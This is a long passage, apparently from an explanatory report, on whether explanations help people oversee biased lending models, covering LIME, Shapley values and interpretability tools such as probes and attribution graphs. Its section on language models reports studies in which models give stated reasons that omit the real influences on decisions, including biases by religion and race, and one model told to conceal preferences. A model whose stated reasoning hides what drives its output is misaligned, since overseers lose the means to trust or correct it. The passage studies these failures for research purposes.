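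Chan's participants became 7.4 percentage points more likely to fund both borrowers when the explanation showed that race and gender had raised the risk rating. That is a relative increase of 40.6%, which implies a rise from about 18% to about 26%, so roughly three in four still followed the model. Participants were also choosing whether to give up expected profit for equal treatment. The model put the second borrower's risk of default above 90%, so many of the overrides may have been bad decisions by the lender's standard. The experiment cannot show whether people would identify applicants whom a model had misjudged.

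Chan let participants pay a small amount to reduce the bonus of someone who had followed a biased recommendation for profit. The average penalty was 13.3% of earnings, and penalties were 51% higher for people who had chosen not to find out about the bias.

These were online participants with a dollar at stake, and a bank could require its officers to open every explanation. But the participants who avoided the explanations most were also the most like real loan officers, whose pay and prospects often depend on repayment.

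A second experiment found a more innocent reason why people pass up explanations. Participants assessed a loan that a model had labelled high risk, possibly because the borrower had been out of work for two years. They said how much they would pay to learn whether the employment gap had caused the label. They were then told that the borrower had spent the time earning a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because they now knew that the label was misleading if the gap had caused it. Yet the amount they offered fell by 25.6%. It rose by 23.7% after Chan explained this reasoning to them. Loan officers who have information about an applicant that the model lacks may need similar training to see how an explanation can help them.

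### Getting people to check

If the explanation appeared by default, people would not have to click to see it, but they could still skip the text or let it persuade them. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to make people examine the recommendation itself.

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, who reviewed earlier experiments, argue that an explanation helps only if it lets the reader verify the answer. For example, anyone can follow a line drawn through a maze and see whether it reaches the exit. The results with logic questions and objective criteria fit their view, but all of that evidence concerns ordinary errors rather than bias. Verification is also harder in lending. An officer can check whether an applicant was out of work for two years, but cannot check whether she will repay late until she has had the loan. An explanation that cites her unemployment could therefore expose a wrong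 fact in her file more easily than a biased forecast.

Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues treat checking as a matter of costs and benefits. In five studies, 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI, and the difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake all affected how often they accepted wrong answers. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) describes the remedy as shifting the costs and benefits of engaging with explanations. Put simply, checking pays if

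(chance the model is wrong) × (chance of catching the error) × (value of catching it) > cost of checking

This also helps explain why people check good models so little. If the bank's model improved from 80% to 95% accuracy, the benefit of checking each file would fall by three-quarters. Nobody has shown that easier checking corrects bias, since the maze experiments involved no protected groups. With a biased loan model, the refused woman bears most of the harm from the error, so the officer may gain little by catching it. Making the explanation easier to read would not increase that gain, and Chan's participants declined explanations that took only a click to see.

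Another approach is to have people decide before they see the model's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), along with making people wait for the answer or ask for it. They start from the theory that people mostly rely on mental shortcuts, and that a well-placed interruption can make them reason more carefully. In their experiment on choosing healthier ingredients for meals, these interruptions reduced reliance on wrong answers more than explanations alone did. People rated the most effective designs worst, which could make them hard to keep in use at a busy bank. Explanations can still persuade people who decide first. The 27 people who answered each puzzle alone before seeing any advice became more confident, but no more accurate, when they read the explanation.

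The meal experiment dealt with ordinary errors too. With a biased model, an officer who decided before seeing the recommendation would have an independent view to compare with it. But that view could reflect the officer's own bias, as it did among the Italian and German professionals who preferred their compatriots.

Designers could also drop the recommendation and show evidence for and against each option. Lane and colleagues suggest giving screeners reasons both to accept and to reject an entry, but they have not tested this. In the nearest test, which used word puzzles, Benk and Miller found that evidence without a recommendation avoided the shift in threshold but did not improve accuracy. Neither study examined biased outputs.

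A simpler remedy is to encourage people to evaluate an AI's recommendations critically. In a field experiment run by Tian Lu of Arizona State University, loan officers who were encouraged to do this made more accurate and fairer decisions, according to ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). Random overrides of a good model lower accuracy, so the improvement in both suggests that the officers caught some of the model's errors. Encouragement costs little, so other lenders could repeat the experiment and count corrective and detrimental overrides separately for men and women.

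## Whether the explanation is true of the model

An officer who reads every explanation critically will still go wrong if the explanation misdescribes the model. Officers can judge whether an explanation is plausible by reading it, but to find out whether it is faithful to the model they would have to experiment on the model, which few of them can do.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) points out that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. Whether the explanation is true of the model is therefore hardly an issue for simple models. For complex models, people depend on post-hoc methods such as LIME and SHAP.

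### LIME: a simple model around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which builds a simple model that imitates the complex one in the neighbourhood of a single case. For a refused loan application, it works roughly like this:

1. Make many altered copies of the application by changing some of its inputs. (For text, LIME deletes words.)
2. Run the complex model on each copy and record the score.
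3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance D from the original, such as exp(−D²/σ²), where σ sets the size of the neighbourhood.
4. Fit a linear score that uses only a few inputs to these weighted results.
5. Show the weights of the linear score as the explanation.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where f is the complex model, L measures how badly g reproduces its outputs on the copies, π gives nearby copies more weight, and Ω is a penalty for complexity.

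LIME can expose real defects in a model. Ribeiro and his co-authors applied it to a model that classified messages as being about atheism or Christianity with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that the model relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which anyone can see have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" happened to appear in 22% of the training messages, almost always ones about atheism.

Ribeiro and colleagues also warn that if the complex model is highly nonlinear even near the case, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest measuring how well the simple model fits the altered copies and showing the user the result. LIME draws these copies at random, so two runs on the same file can give different weights. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that users should not overlook the uncertainty in these explanations.

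### Shapley values: an average over orderings

SHAP, the method that Lundberg and Lee introduced, adapts an idea from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. It starts from the average score, as if the bank knew nothing about the applicant, and then reveals her inputs one at a time. Whenever the expected score changes, the input just revealed gets the credit. Because the credit can depend on the order, the method averages over all possible orders. The result for input i is its Shapley value:

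φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, S is a set of inputs revealed before i, |S| is its size, and v(S) is the expected score once the bank knows the inputs in S. The sum covers every S, and the factorials give the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. For a linear score with independent inputs, the formula gives the same attributions as the simpler rule used earlier for the three loan models.

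Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values have three attractive properties at once. One is that the attributions and the average score add up to the applicant's score. But the proof does not specify how to calculate v(S), and that choice matters when inputs are correlated. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls the choice a source of controversy.

Suppose a form records each applicant's sex and title, and every woman is "Ms" and every man "Mr". The model subtracts 0.8 points for "Ms" and ignores the column for sex. Half of the applicants are women, so the average deduction is 0.4, and a woman scores 0.4 points below average. The conditional version of Shapley values uses the correlation: once the bank knows that the applicant is a woman, it expects the title "Ms". The marginal version ignores the correlation and fills in an unknown title from a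 randomly chosen applicant. For a woman, the two versions give these results:

| | Title revealed first | Sex revealed first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional: title | −0.4 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Conditional: sex | 0 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Marginal: title | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Marginal: sex | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The conditional version splits the credit equally between title and sex, although the model never uses sex. The marginal version correctly gives all the credit to title, but to do so it scores women called "Mr", who do not appear in the data. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) notes that some of these invented combinations may be physically impossible. A complex model's scores for such cases can be arbitrary, because its training data contained nothing like them.

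*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) describes the marginal version as true to the model and the conditional version as true to the data, and argues that neither is right for every purpose. The choice can determine whether an officer sees any sign of bias. The earlier model, for example, subtracts a point for attending a women's college and has no access to sex. If the bank records sex separately, the conditional version puts −0.05 for sex on every woman's chart and +0.05 on every man's, while the marginal version puts zero on both. The conditional version misdescribes the calculation, which doesn't use sex, but it hints at the pattern between groups. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) nevertheless calls this kind of attribution "socially misleading about the true source of discrimination", because it spreads the blame between a protected attribute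 and its proxies.

Sharing credit between correlated inputs can also push an important factor down the chart. If sex and title get −0.2 each, both rank below a loan size with −0.3, although together they lower the applicant's score by 0.4 points. According to *Explaining the Unexplained* (2024), an input gets little or no credit in the orders where a correlated input comes before it, so less important inputs that lack a correlated input can rank above it.

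The attribution can even move from one input to another while every decision stays the same. If the bank retrained its model, the new one might subtract the 0.8 points for sex and ignore the title. Every applicant would get the same score as before, but the marginal chart would now attribute the deduction to sex. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs are this closely correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. In the loan example, a ranking that is faithful to each model changes when the bank retrains, so a ranking that stays the same is wrong about at least one of the models. Ranking the two inputs as tied avoids both problems but leaves the ranking incomplete. The result also applies to the conditional version when the two inputs have equal effects.

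Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computation. With 20 inputs there are over a million sets, so software usually estimates the values from a sample and assumes the inputs are independent. More computing power would not solve every problem. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) constructs cases in which even the exact values give some credit to an irrelevant input and none to a relevant one. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, conclude that attempts to fix the mathematics add complications, such as the need for causal reasoning. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, still lists correlated inputs and misleading importance scores among the method's limitations.

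### Why methods disagree

Different methods often produce different explanations of the same output. Of the practitioners interviewed for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% had run into this in their daily work. Practitioners have little concrete evidence about which explanation to trust, according to *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023).

Sometimes both explanations are correct answers to different questions. Suppose a model adds one point for an income of at least $50,000, which half of the applicants have, and an applicant earns $60,000. SHAP gives her income +0.5, because she gets one point and the average applicant gets half a point. LIME with a small neighbourhood gives it zero, because earning slightly more or less would not change her score. With a neighbourhood large enough to include incomes below $50,000, LIME would give a positive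 number too. The user chooses the size of the neighbourhood, and the right size depends on what the user wants to know.

An attribution of zero can also mislead. If a model subtracts points for every year of age, an applicant of exactly average age still gets an attribution of zero for age, and an officer might take this as proof that the model does not discriminate by age.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove how far such misreadings can go. Their theorem covers methods whose attributions add up to the difference from the average output and which treat an input on its own when it does not interact with others. SHAP qualifies, and so does Integrated Gradients, another popular method. Suppose someone has to decide from an attribution alone whether a model's output responds to small changes in an input. Sensitivity is the chance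 of answering yes when it does respond, and specificity is the chance of answering no when it doesn't. In the worst case over all the models in question,

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin would reach 1, so the attribution is not guaranteed to do better than guessing. This is because the comparison with the average makes each attribution depend on the model's outputs for applicants who are nothing like this one. Two models can therefore behave in opposite ways for this applicant and everyone similar to her, and still give her the same attribution.

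The theorem applies to flexible models such as neural networks, not to linear ones, and the worst case it describes may be rare. Bilodeau and his co-authors therefore also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, one of them about credit approval. They tested whether explanation methods could show if raising an input would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME and other local methods sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method did on images. The tests covered only small changes near one case, so they do not show that SHAP fails to compare an applicant with the average. But an officer would naturally want to know whether the applicant would have been approved if an input had been different, and the chart is not a reliable guide to that.

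Bilodeau and colleagues recommend answering such questions directly, by changing the input and running the model again. For one input, the chance of noticing that a model responds to it is

1 − (1 − 2ε ÷ (L × δ))ⁿ

where n is the number of runs, ε is the smallest change in output that matters, δ is the range over which one varies the input, and L is the steepest slope the model can have. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five runs give a 92% chance. The cost rises steeply when inputs may act in combination, and testing ten of them together takes roughly 20,000 runs for a chance of over 90%.

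### Cues nobody thought to look for

Direct testing requires the tester to know which input to change. People often hope that an explanation will point them to something they had not suspected. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this hope on models that classified X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They planted a cue (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) in the training images for one class. They counted a model as defective if adding the cue to other images made it switch its prediction to that class more than 85% of the time.

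Heatmaps highlighted the tag when the researchers knew about it and examined images that contained it. Blur was hard to detect even for people who knew about it. On images without the cue, none of the methods reliably revealed that the model was defective. The heatmaps also highlighted the tag for sound models that did not rely on it.

The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model themselves, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. Some participants received a warning about possible irrelevant cues. The median answers, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), were:

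| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Defective model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Defective model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made people somewhat more doubtful about the defective model, but without a warning, the median rating never fell below the middle of the scale. People clearly rejected the model only when they had been warned and were shown how much named concepts influenced its output. This method requires someone to name the suspicious concept beforehand.

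These were image models, and Adebayo and colleagues say their findings may not carry over to other kinds of data. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) compares explanations differently and reaches a more optimistic conclusion about whether some of them can detect unknown cues. Still, Bryn Mawr, a women's college, is an unknown cue to an officer who has never heard of it.

All of these failures occur even when everyone is honest. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* also warns of manipulation, and a dishonest developer can produce explanations that hide a model's discrimination.

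### The reasons a language model gives

LIME and SHAP at least run the model on altered inputs, while a language model's stated reasoning involves no such test. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Turpin and colleagues, drew attention to the problem in 2023. Later researchers planted cues in questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer, and checked whether the model's reasoning acknowledged them. In a test by Chua and Evans, models trained to reason at length acknowledged the cue in 59% of cases and ordinary models in 7%.

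Planted cues are artificial, so Arcuschin and colleagues built an automated search for biases that nobody had planted. The search looks for "unverbalized biases", which are input attributes that systematically change a model's decisions but rarely appear in its stated reasons. They applied the search to seven language models that made decisions about job interviews, loans and university admissions.

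The search begins when a language model reads 30 sample applications for a task and proposes attributes that might matter. For each attribute, another model writes two versions of every application that differ, as far as possible, only in that attribute. The model under test then decides on both versions. Most pairs get the same decision, and the informative pairs are those in which the decisions differ.

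Suppose the attribute is religion, and 350 of 2,500 pairs flip. In 221 of them the model approves only the applicant from a minority religion, and in 129 only the one from the majority religion. The difference of 92 is 3.7% of all pairs. If religion made no difference, flips in the two directions would be equally likely. McNemar's test measures how far the counts depart from that:

(221 − 129)² ÷ (221 + 129) ≈ 24

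Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 one time in 20. The search tests dozens of attributes, so some would pass the usual 5% threshold by luck. Arcuschin and his co-authors therefore divided that threshold by the number of attributes.

A second language model reads the reasoning in the flipped pairs to check whether the first disclosed the bias. If it finds the attribute cited in more than 30% of them, the attribute does not count as unverbalized. Dismissing the attribute as irrelevant counts as citing it, but merely repeating a fact from the application does not. The choice of 30% matters little, since models cited most attributes either far more or far less often than that.

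The counts above are invented, but the 3.7 points are real. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, approved applicants from minority religions that much more often, and the odds of this happening by chance were less than one in a million. Its reasoning mentioned religion in 12.4% of the flipped cases. In the pair described earlier, its reasoning treated the applicant's debts as insurmountable in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Another pair concerned a janitor who reported an income of $156,564. The model refused the loan when he was described as Caucasian, on the grounds that the income was suspicious for his occupation, and approved it when he was described as African American, on the grounds that the income was strong. An officer who saw only one version would have found either reason sensible.

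Language models can give different answers to the same question, so a single pair is weaker evidence than it seems. Some of these decisions might have flipped without any change to the application, which is why the test looks at the imbalance over many pairs. The same randomness affects the 12.4% figure, which would be about 43 of the 350 flips in the invented example. If all 43 were among the 92 extra approvals that religion explains, the model would have disclosed religion's influence in nearly half of the cases where it mattered. The true disclosure rate could therefore be well above 12.4%, though the model would still have failed to disclose that influence in many decisions.

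Across six of the models, all 22 unverbalized gender biases favoured women, and all 21 racial or ethnic ones favoured minorities. These totals separately count different ways of signalling the same attribute, such as names and pronouns. The few such biases found in the seventh model, Grok 4.1 Fast, were in the same direction. Karvonen and Marks had earlier found the same pattern by hand on the same CVs. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected, but they did not test this. Some models also favoured formal writing, fluent English or, in one case, knowledge of Spanish.

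The shifts ranged from 1.5 to 6 points, far smaller than the 20-point gap at the imaginary bank. A shift of 3 points changes about 30 decisions in every 1,000. Some of the measured shifts may come from flaws in the paired applications, since rewriting a CV to change one attribute can change others too. An automatic check for this removed 42% of the proposed attributes, but it was not perfect. To test the search, the researchers told one model to follow certain preferences and conceal them. The search found 34 of the 40 preferences and got the direction right each time.

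For human oversight, the direction of the bias matters as much as its size. An officer who expects bias against women and minorities would be checking for bias in the wrong direction, and nothing in the stated reasons would correct that expectation.

### Whether stated reasoning is still worth monitoring

Defenders of monitoring reply that models often mention what influences them. The results of Arcuschin and his co-authors seem to support this. Of the combinations of model and attribute that did not yield an unverbalized bias, 83% were ruled out because the model had cited the attribute. Models often mentioned large influences. For example, moving a job applicant's address to the employer's city raised the acceptance rate by 20 points, and the model cited location in every case where the decision changed.

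But the 83% is not the share of biases that models disclose, because in 47% of the combinations the researchers never tested whether the attribute affected decisions. They excluded these because the model had already cited the attribute in more than 30% of its ordinary responses. In the other 36%, the model cited the attribute too often once the paired testing began. Many of the attributes were also things anyone would expect an assessor to discuss, such as seniority or years of experience, so a model's citing them is weak evidence that it would also cite religion.

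Disclosure also varies with the task and the model. When one model screened CVs, good English raised the acceptance rate by 21.5 points, and 79% of the model's responses mentioned it. In loan decisions, good English raised approval by 2 to 5 points across three models, but their responses rarely mentioned it. One race-related attribute appeared in 6% of GPT-4.1's ordinary responses and 67.5% of Grok's. Even a mention can mislead, since Grok's responses sometimes noted an applicant's background but described it as irrelevant to the loan.

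Arcuschin and his co-authors compared two models built on the same base, one trained to reason and one not, and found almost no difference in how much they disclosed. In both, about 97% of the attributes that affected loan decisions were ruled out as hidden biases because the model cited them, and three biases remained hidden. Models trained to reason had often acknowledged planted cues, but perhaps a cue such as a remark about a professor is easier for a model to report than a preference it absorbed in training.

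Logically coherent reasoning does not indicate an unbiased answer either. In *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026) asked five models questions about men and women that could not be answered from the information given, so the right response was always that one could not tell. Asking the models to think step by step had mixed effects. On one set of questions, it raised Mistral-7B's share of right responses from 64% to 95%, but on another, QwQ, a model trained to reason, fell from 85% to 68%. Pearman and colleagues used classifiers trained on 257 hand-labelled examples to assess more than 27,000 pieces of reasoning. They found logically coherent reasoning about as often before biased answers as before unbiased ones.

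Reading the stated reasons takes little effort and sometimes reveals a bias, so a bank that uses a language model has little reason not to do it. The officer should look closer if the reasoning cites an applicant's religion, but has learned little about whether religion influenced the output if it doesn't.

Paired testing gives better evidence and does not depend on any explanation. It also works for ordinary scoring models, but it would not reveal the penalty for women's colleges unless someone thought to vary the college. The automated search has a similar limit, since it tests only the attributes that a language model proposes. It also needs many cases. With 1,600 pairs, it could reliably detect shifts of about 4 or 5 points but would miss many smaller ones. The seven models date from 2025, so current models may not have the same biases. The bank can run paired tests before its officers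 start using a model, since an officer cannot run them from a single file, and it would need to repeat them whenever it changed the model.

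## Why very large networks are hard to explain

The bank would need fewer explanations and tests if it could understand its model by reading the weights. It can do this with a linear loan score, which has only a handful. Large neural networks, including language models, also consist of weights, and anyone with a copy of the file can print them. But the loan officer would learn almost nothing from the printout, for several reasons.

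### Billions of weights without names

A neural network consists of simple units called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and applies a fixed function to the sum, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. The result, called the neuron's activation, becomes an input to neurons in later layers. A language model takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for each possible next token.

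Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that anyone can download, has about 35 billion weights. A person reading one per second would need 1,100 years, though a computer can read them much faster. The main obstacle is that most weights in a large network connect neurons that have no names, whereas each weight in the loan score belongs to a named input, such as "college". Someone has to work out what the neurons respond to before the weights mean anything.

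### More concepts than neurons

A single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Suppose two neurons in a network must represent three facts about an applicant: a women's college, a farm and a past bankruptcy. The network can give each fact its own direction, like arrows on a clock face pointing to 3, 11 and 7. To detect a fact, a later layer multiplies each neuron's activation by the matching coordinate of that fact's arrow and adds the results.

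| Application mentions | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Signal for college | Signal for farm | Signal for bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| College | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Farm | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Bankruptcy | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| College and farm | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the later layer ignores negative signals, it identifies any one fact perfectly. Two facts together give weaker signals, and all three together cancel out. This arrangement, which researchers call superposition, works well as long as the facts rarely occur together. A network with thousands of neurons has room for far more directions that barely interfere with each other.

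An auditor who looked for a "women's college neuron" in this network would not find one, because neuron 1 responds to all three facts. Finding the three directions would help, but the connections between them could still mislead the auditor. The table shows a link of −0.5 between the college and the signal for a farm, although the network has no use for it. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) call these links interference weights and point out that two concepts that never occur together can still have a strong link that looks useful. An auditor who found a strong link between women's colleges and refusals would therefore have to run the model to learn whether the link ever affects a decision.

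In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (November 2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, argued that neurons are much easier to read than this account suggests. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in most of the Qwen model's neurons, and the model's loss, a measure of its errors in predicting text, rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron responds to. Using the description, another model could tell a passage that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

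Their colleague Cammarata goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers misread the original evidence for superposition. He estimates that about 90% of neurons in a similar model have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, though in an older model and by a different standard. He calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

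These results suggest that superposition is a smaller obstacle than it seemed a few years ago. They do not yet give the loan officer an explanation, because a list of what neurons respond to does not show how the model reached a decision. Telling an activating passage from random text is also a fairly easy test. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a single fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so even a readable fact is spread across many of them.

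### What a short explanation leaves out

Suppose a network's score for an applicant is the sum of 1,000 small contributions, and the explanation lists the largest ten, each between 0.2 and 0.5 points. The applicant's sex contributes −0.02 and everything else adds up to +0.01, so the total is −0.01 and the bank refuses her. Every line of the explanation is true, but the explanation omits her sex, which decided the outcome.

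A longer list would include it, but nobody would read 1,000 lines for each file. This matters especially for bias, because a small influence can change the outcome of borderline applications without changing the rest. That would produce shifts of a few percentage points, like those that Arcuschin and colleagues measured in language models.

Real networks are harder to explain than this example because their contributions interact instead of just adding up. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by their employer, Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Their most consistent finding was that the computation is very complicated, even for simple questions. They concluded that only "an overwhelmingly large causal graph" could describe it faithfully.

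### No answer key

An auditor can check an explanation of the loan score against the weights. For a large network, nobody knows the right explanation beforehand, so researchers instead change something inside the network and see whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. If the explanation is that an applicant was refused because of their college, then suppressing the network's representation of the college should turn the refusal into an approval. This test can confirm that the college was a cause, but it does not reveal causes missing from the explanation.

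Researchers can also deliberately train a behaviour into a model and test whether an explanation method finds it. They can check the result because they already know what the method should find, but a bias added on purpose may be easier to find than one a model learned from ordinary text.

*Reify This* (Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht, 2026) argues that the problem starts earlier, with the concepts themselves, because interpretability research mistakes abstractions and statistical artefacts for real things. A researcher who finds a pattern of activations and labels it "women's college" could be making this mistake. The objection is somewhat weaker when suppressing the pattern changes the output as predicted, because an artefact would be unlikely to have that effect. But the label could still be wrong. The pattern might respond to small colleges, for example, and not only to those for women.

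### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that tries to read one concept from a network's activations. To build one for sex, researchers run the network on many applications, label each one by the applicant's sex, and fit weights w and a constant c so that

probability that the applicant is a woman = σ(w · h + c)

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, w · h is their weighted sum, and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. The researchers then test the probe on new applications.

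An accurate probe shows that the information is present in the network, not that the network uses it. If an application names Bryn Mawr, a women's college, a capable language model's activations will probably reveal that the applicant is a woman, even if the model would have made the same decision for a man. To test whether the model uses this information, researchers have to change the activations and run the rest of the network again.

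Pearman and colleagues used probes to study the gender questions on which step-by-step reasoning had mixed effects. The probes predicted whether a model would choose the stereotyped answer, the opposite answer or "cannot tell". Most were accurate with or without step-by-step reasoning, including in layers that paid little special attention to the stereotyped words. The researchers conclude that reasoning changes the bias only superficially. The evidence more firmly supports the narrower claim that the activations contain information about the coming answer, because a probe could predict that answer whatever had caused it. The researchers excluded one model's results on two sets of questions because it gave too few biased answers to train the probes.

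Probes need labelled examples, so they find only the concepts that someone chose to look for. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap tried to detect harmful text with single neurons, which need no labels. The neurons did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to find a network's concepts without being told what they are. It is a second, simpler network that rewrites the activations h as a combination of many "features", only a few of which are active at once. In a common version,

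f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

where f lists the strength of each feature, ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and ĥ is the attempt to rebuild h from the features. The weights W and constants b come from training, which minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ f

The reconstruction term, ‖h − ĥ‖², measures how much of the original activations the features fail to reproduce. The sparsity term is the sum of all the feature strengths multiplied by λ, so a larger λ penalizes the use of features more heavily. For the applicant who went to a women's college, an ideal autoencoder would turn the two activations (1, 0) back into three features, with the college feature on and the other two off. A person or a language model then names each feature based on the texts that activate it most.

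The price of sparsity falls on weak signals. Suppose a concept is present with strength a, and no other concept is present. The best value for its feature minimises (a − f)² + λf, which gives

f = a − λ/2, or zero if a is smaller than λ/2

With λ = 0.2, a concept of strength 1 gets a feature of 0.9, but one of strength 0.08 disappears. A lower λ would keep the weak concept but activate more features, which makes the result harder to read. Newer designs limit the number of active features in other ways, but these can also drop weak ones. If a model guesses an applicant's sex from slight hints in her writing, the autoencoder may therefore leave out the feature an auditor is looking for.

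Earlier autoencoders lost a great deal of information. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that when a single layer's activations are replaced with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the language model usually predicts text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. That estimate is two years old and came from extrapolation, but it shows why a list of sensible-looking features can still be a poor copy of the network.

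### Attribution graphs

Features show which concepts are active, and an attribution graph is meant to show how those concepts combine to produce a single output. Lindsey and colleagues built their graphs in five steps.

1. Train a replacement for the neurons, using 30 million features that imitate what the neurons do. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Circuit Tracing* calls this component a cross-layer transcoder.
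2. Run the original model on a text and record how far the replacement's activations differ from the real ones. Add these differences back as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret.
3. Keep the original model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between words, and treat them as fixed.
4. Calculate how much each feature contributes to later features and to the output, and remove the small contributions.
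5. Group related features by hand and name the groups.

With the attention patterns fixed, the effects of earlier features on a later one simply add up:

input to a feature = Σ (activation of earlier feature × weight of the link) + errors + constant

For the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph showed Dallas features activating Texas features, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer, Austin. The researchers then suppressed the Texas features in the real model and activated California features instead. The model answered Sacramento, as expected from the graph. A similar graph for a loan application could be very useful, because it might show the name Bryn Mawr activating features for a women's college, and those features lowering the chance of approval.

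However, the method often fails. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the texts they tried, and they say that even those graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. According to Knowledge Atlas's summary, *Circuit Tracing* reports that the largest replacement model agreed with the original on the most likely next token for only half of the texts. The error nodes make up the difference, but what they add is unexplained.

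The graphs also take time to interpret. A trained person could often spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually understood the overall picture in one or two hours, not counting the checks. At that rate, the bank's 200 applications would take 200 to 400 hours. If the success rate were also the same, about 50 of them would yield a useful graph. These figures date from early 2025, and AI agents can now do some of the work, as they did in writing neuron descriptions for Goodfire.

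A graph that shows no bias is weak evidence that the model is unbiased. Lindsey and colleagues warn of a "very significant likelihood" of missing an important computation, and say that finding no problems should change an assessment of a model's safety only slightly. A graph that does show a bias is more useful, because researchers can test the finding by intervening in the model.

### Plain descriptions and practical aims

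*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method that produces ordinary sentences instead of a diagram. The method trains one copy of a language model to describe a set of activations in words and another copy to rebuild the activations from the description. The more accurate the reconstruction, the more information about the activations the description must contain. The descriptions can reveal a user's gender or occupation when the context implies it. If an application names Bryn Mawr, for example, the description might mention that the applicant is a woman.

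The officer could read such a description in seconds, but would again learn only that the information was present. The training also does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so the researchers checked their examples with independent methods, which the officer could not do.

Two leading laboratories have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. According to Lindsey (2026) in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Anthropic's team had long aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks. By December 2026, it was focusing on work likely to help with safety immediately or within about 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

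Neither change proves that a full explanation is impossible, and Goodfire's results give some reason for optimism. One of Lindsey's reasons for the change makes the research more urgent. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out the steps, so their written reasoning may become less useful for catching mistakes. Still, a bank choosing a model today cannot count on anyone being able to explain it fully.

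### Removing race and gender from the computation

Karvonen and Marks (2025) got the best result on bias without trying to explain the models' decisions. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, they asked language models to decide which job candidates to interview. They gave each model versions of the same real CV that differed only in signs of race or gender, such as the name. Every prompt also included one of four warnings against bias, ranging from a short reminder of discrimination law to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles.

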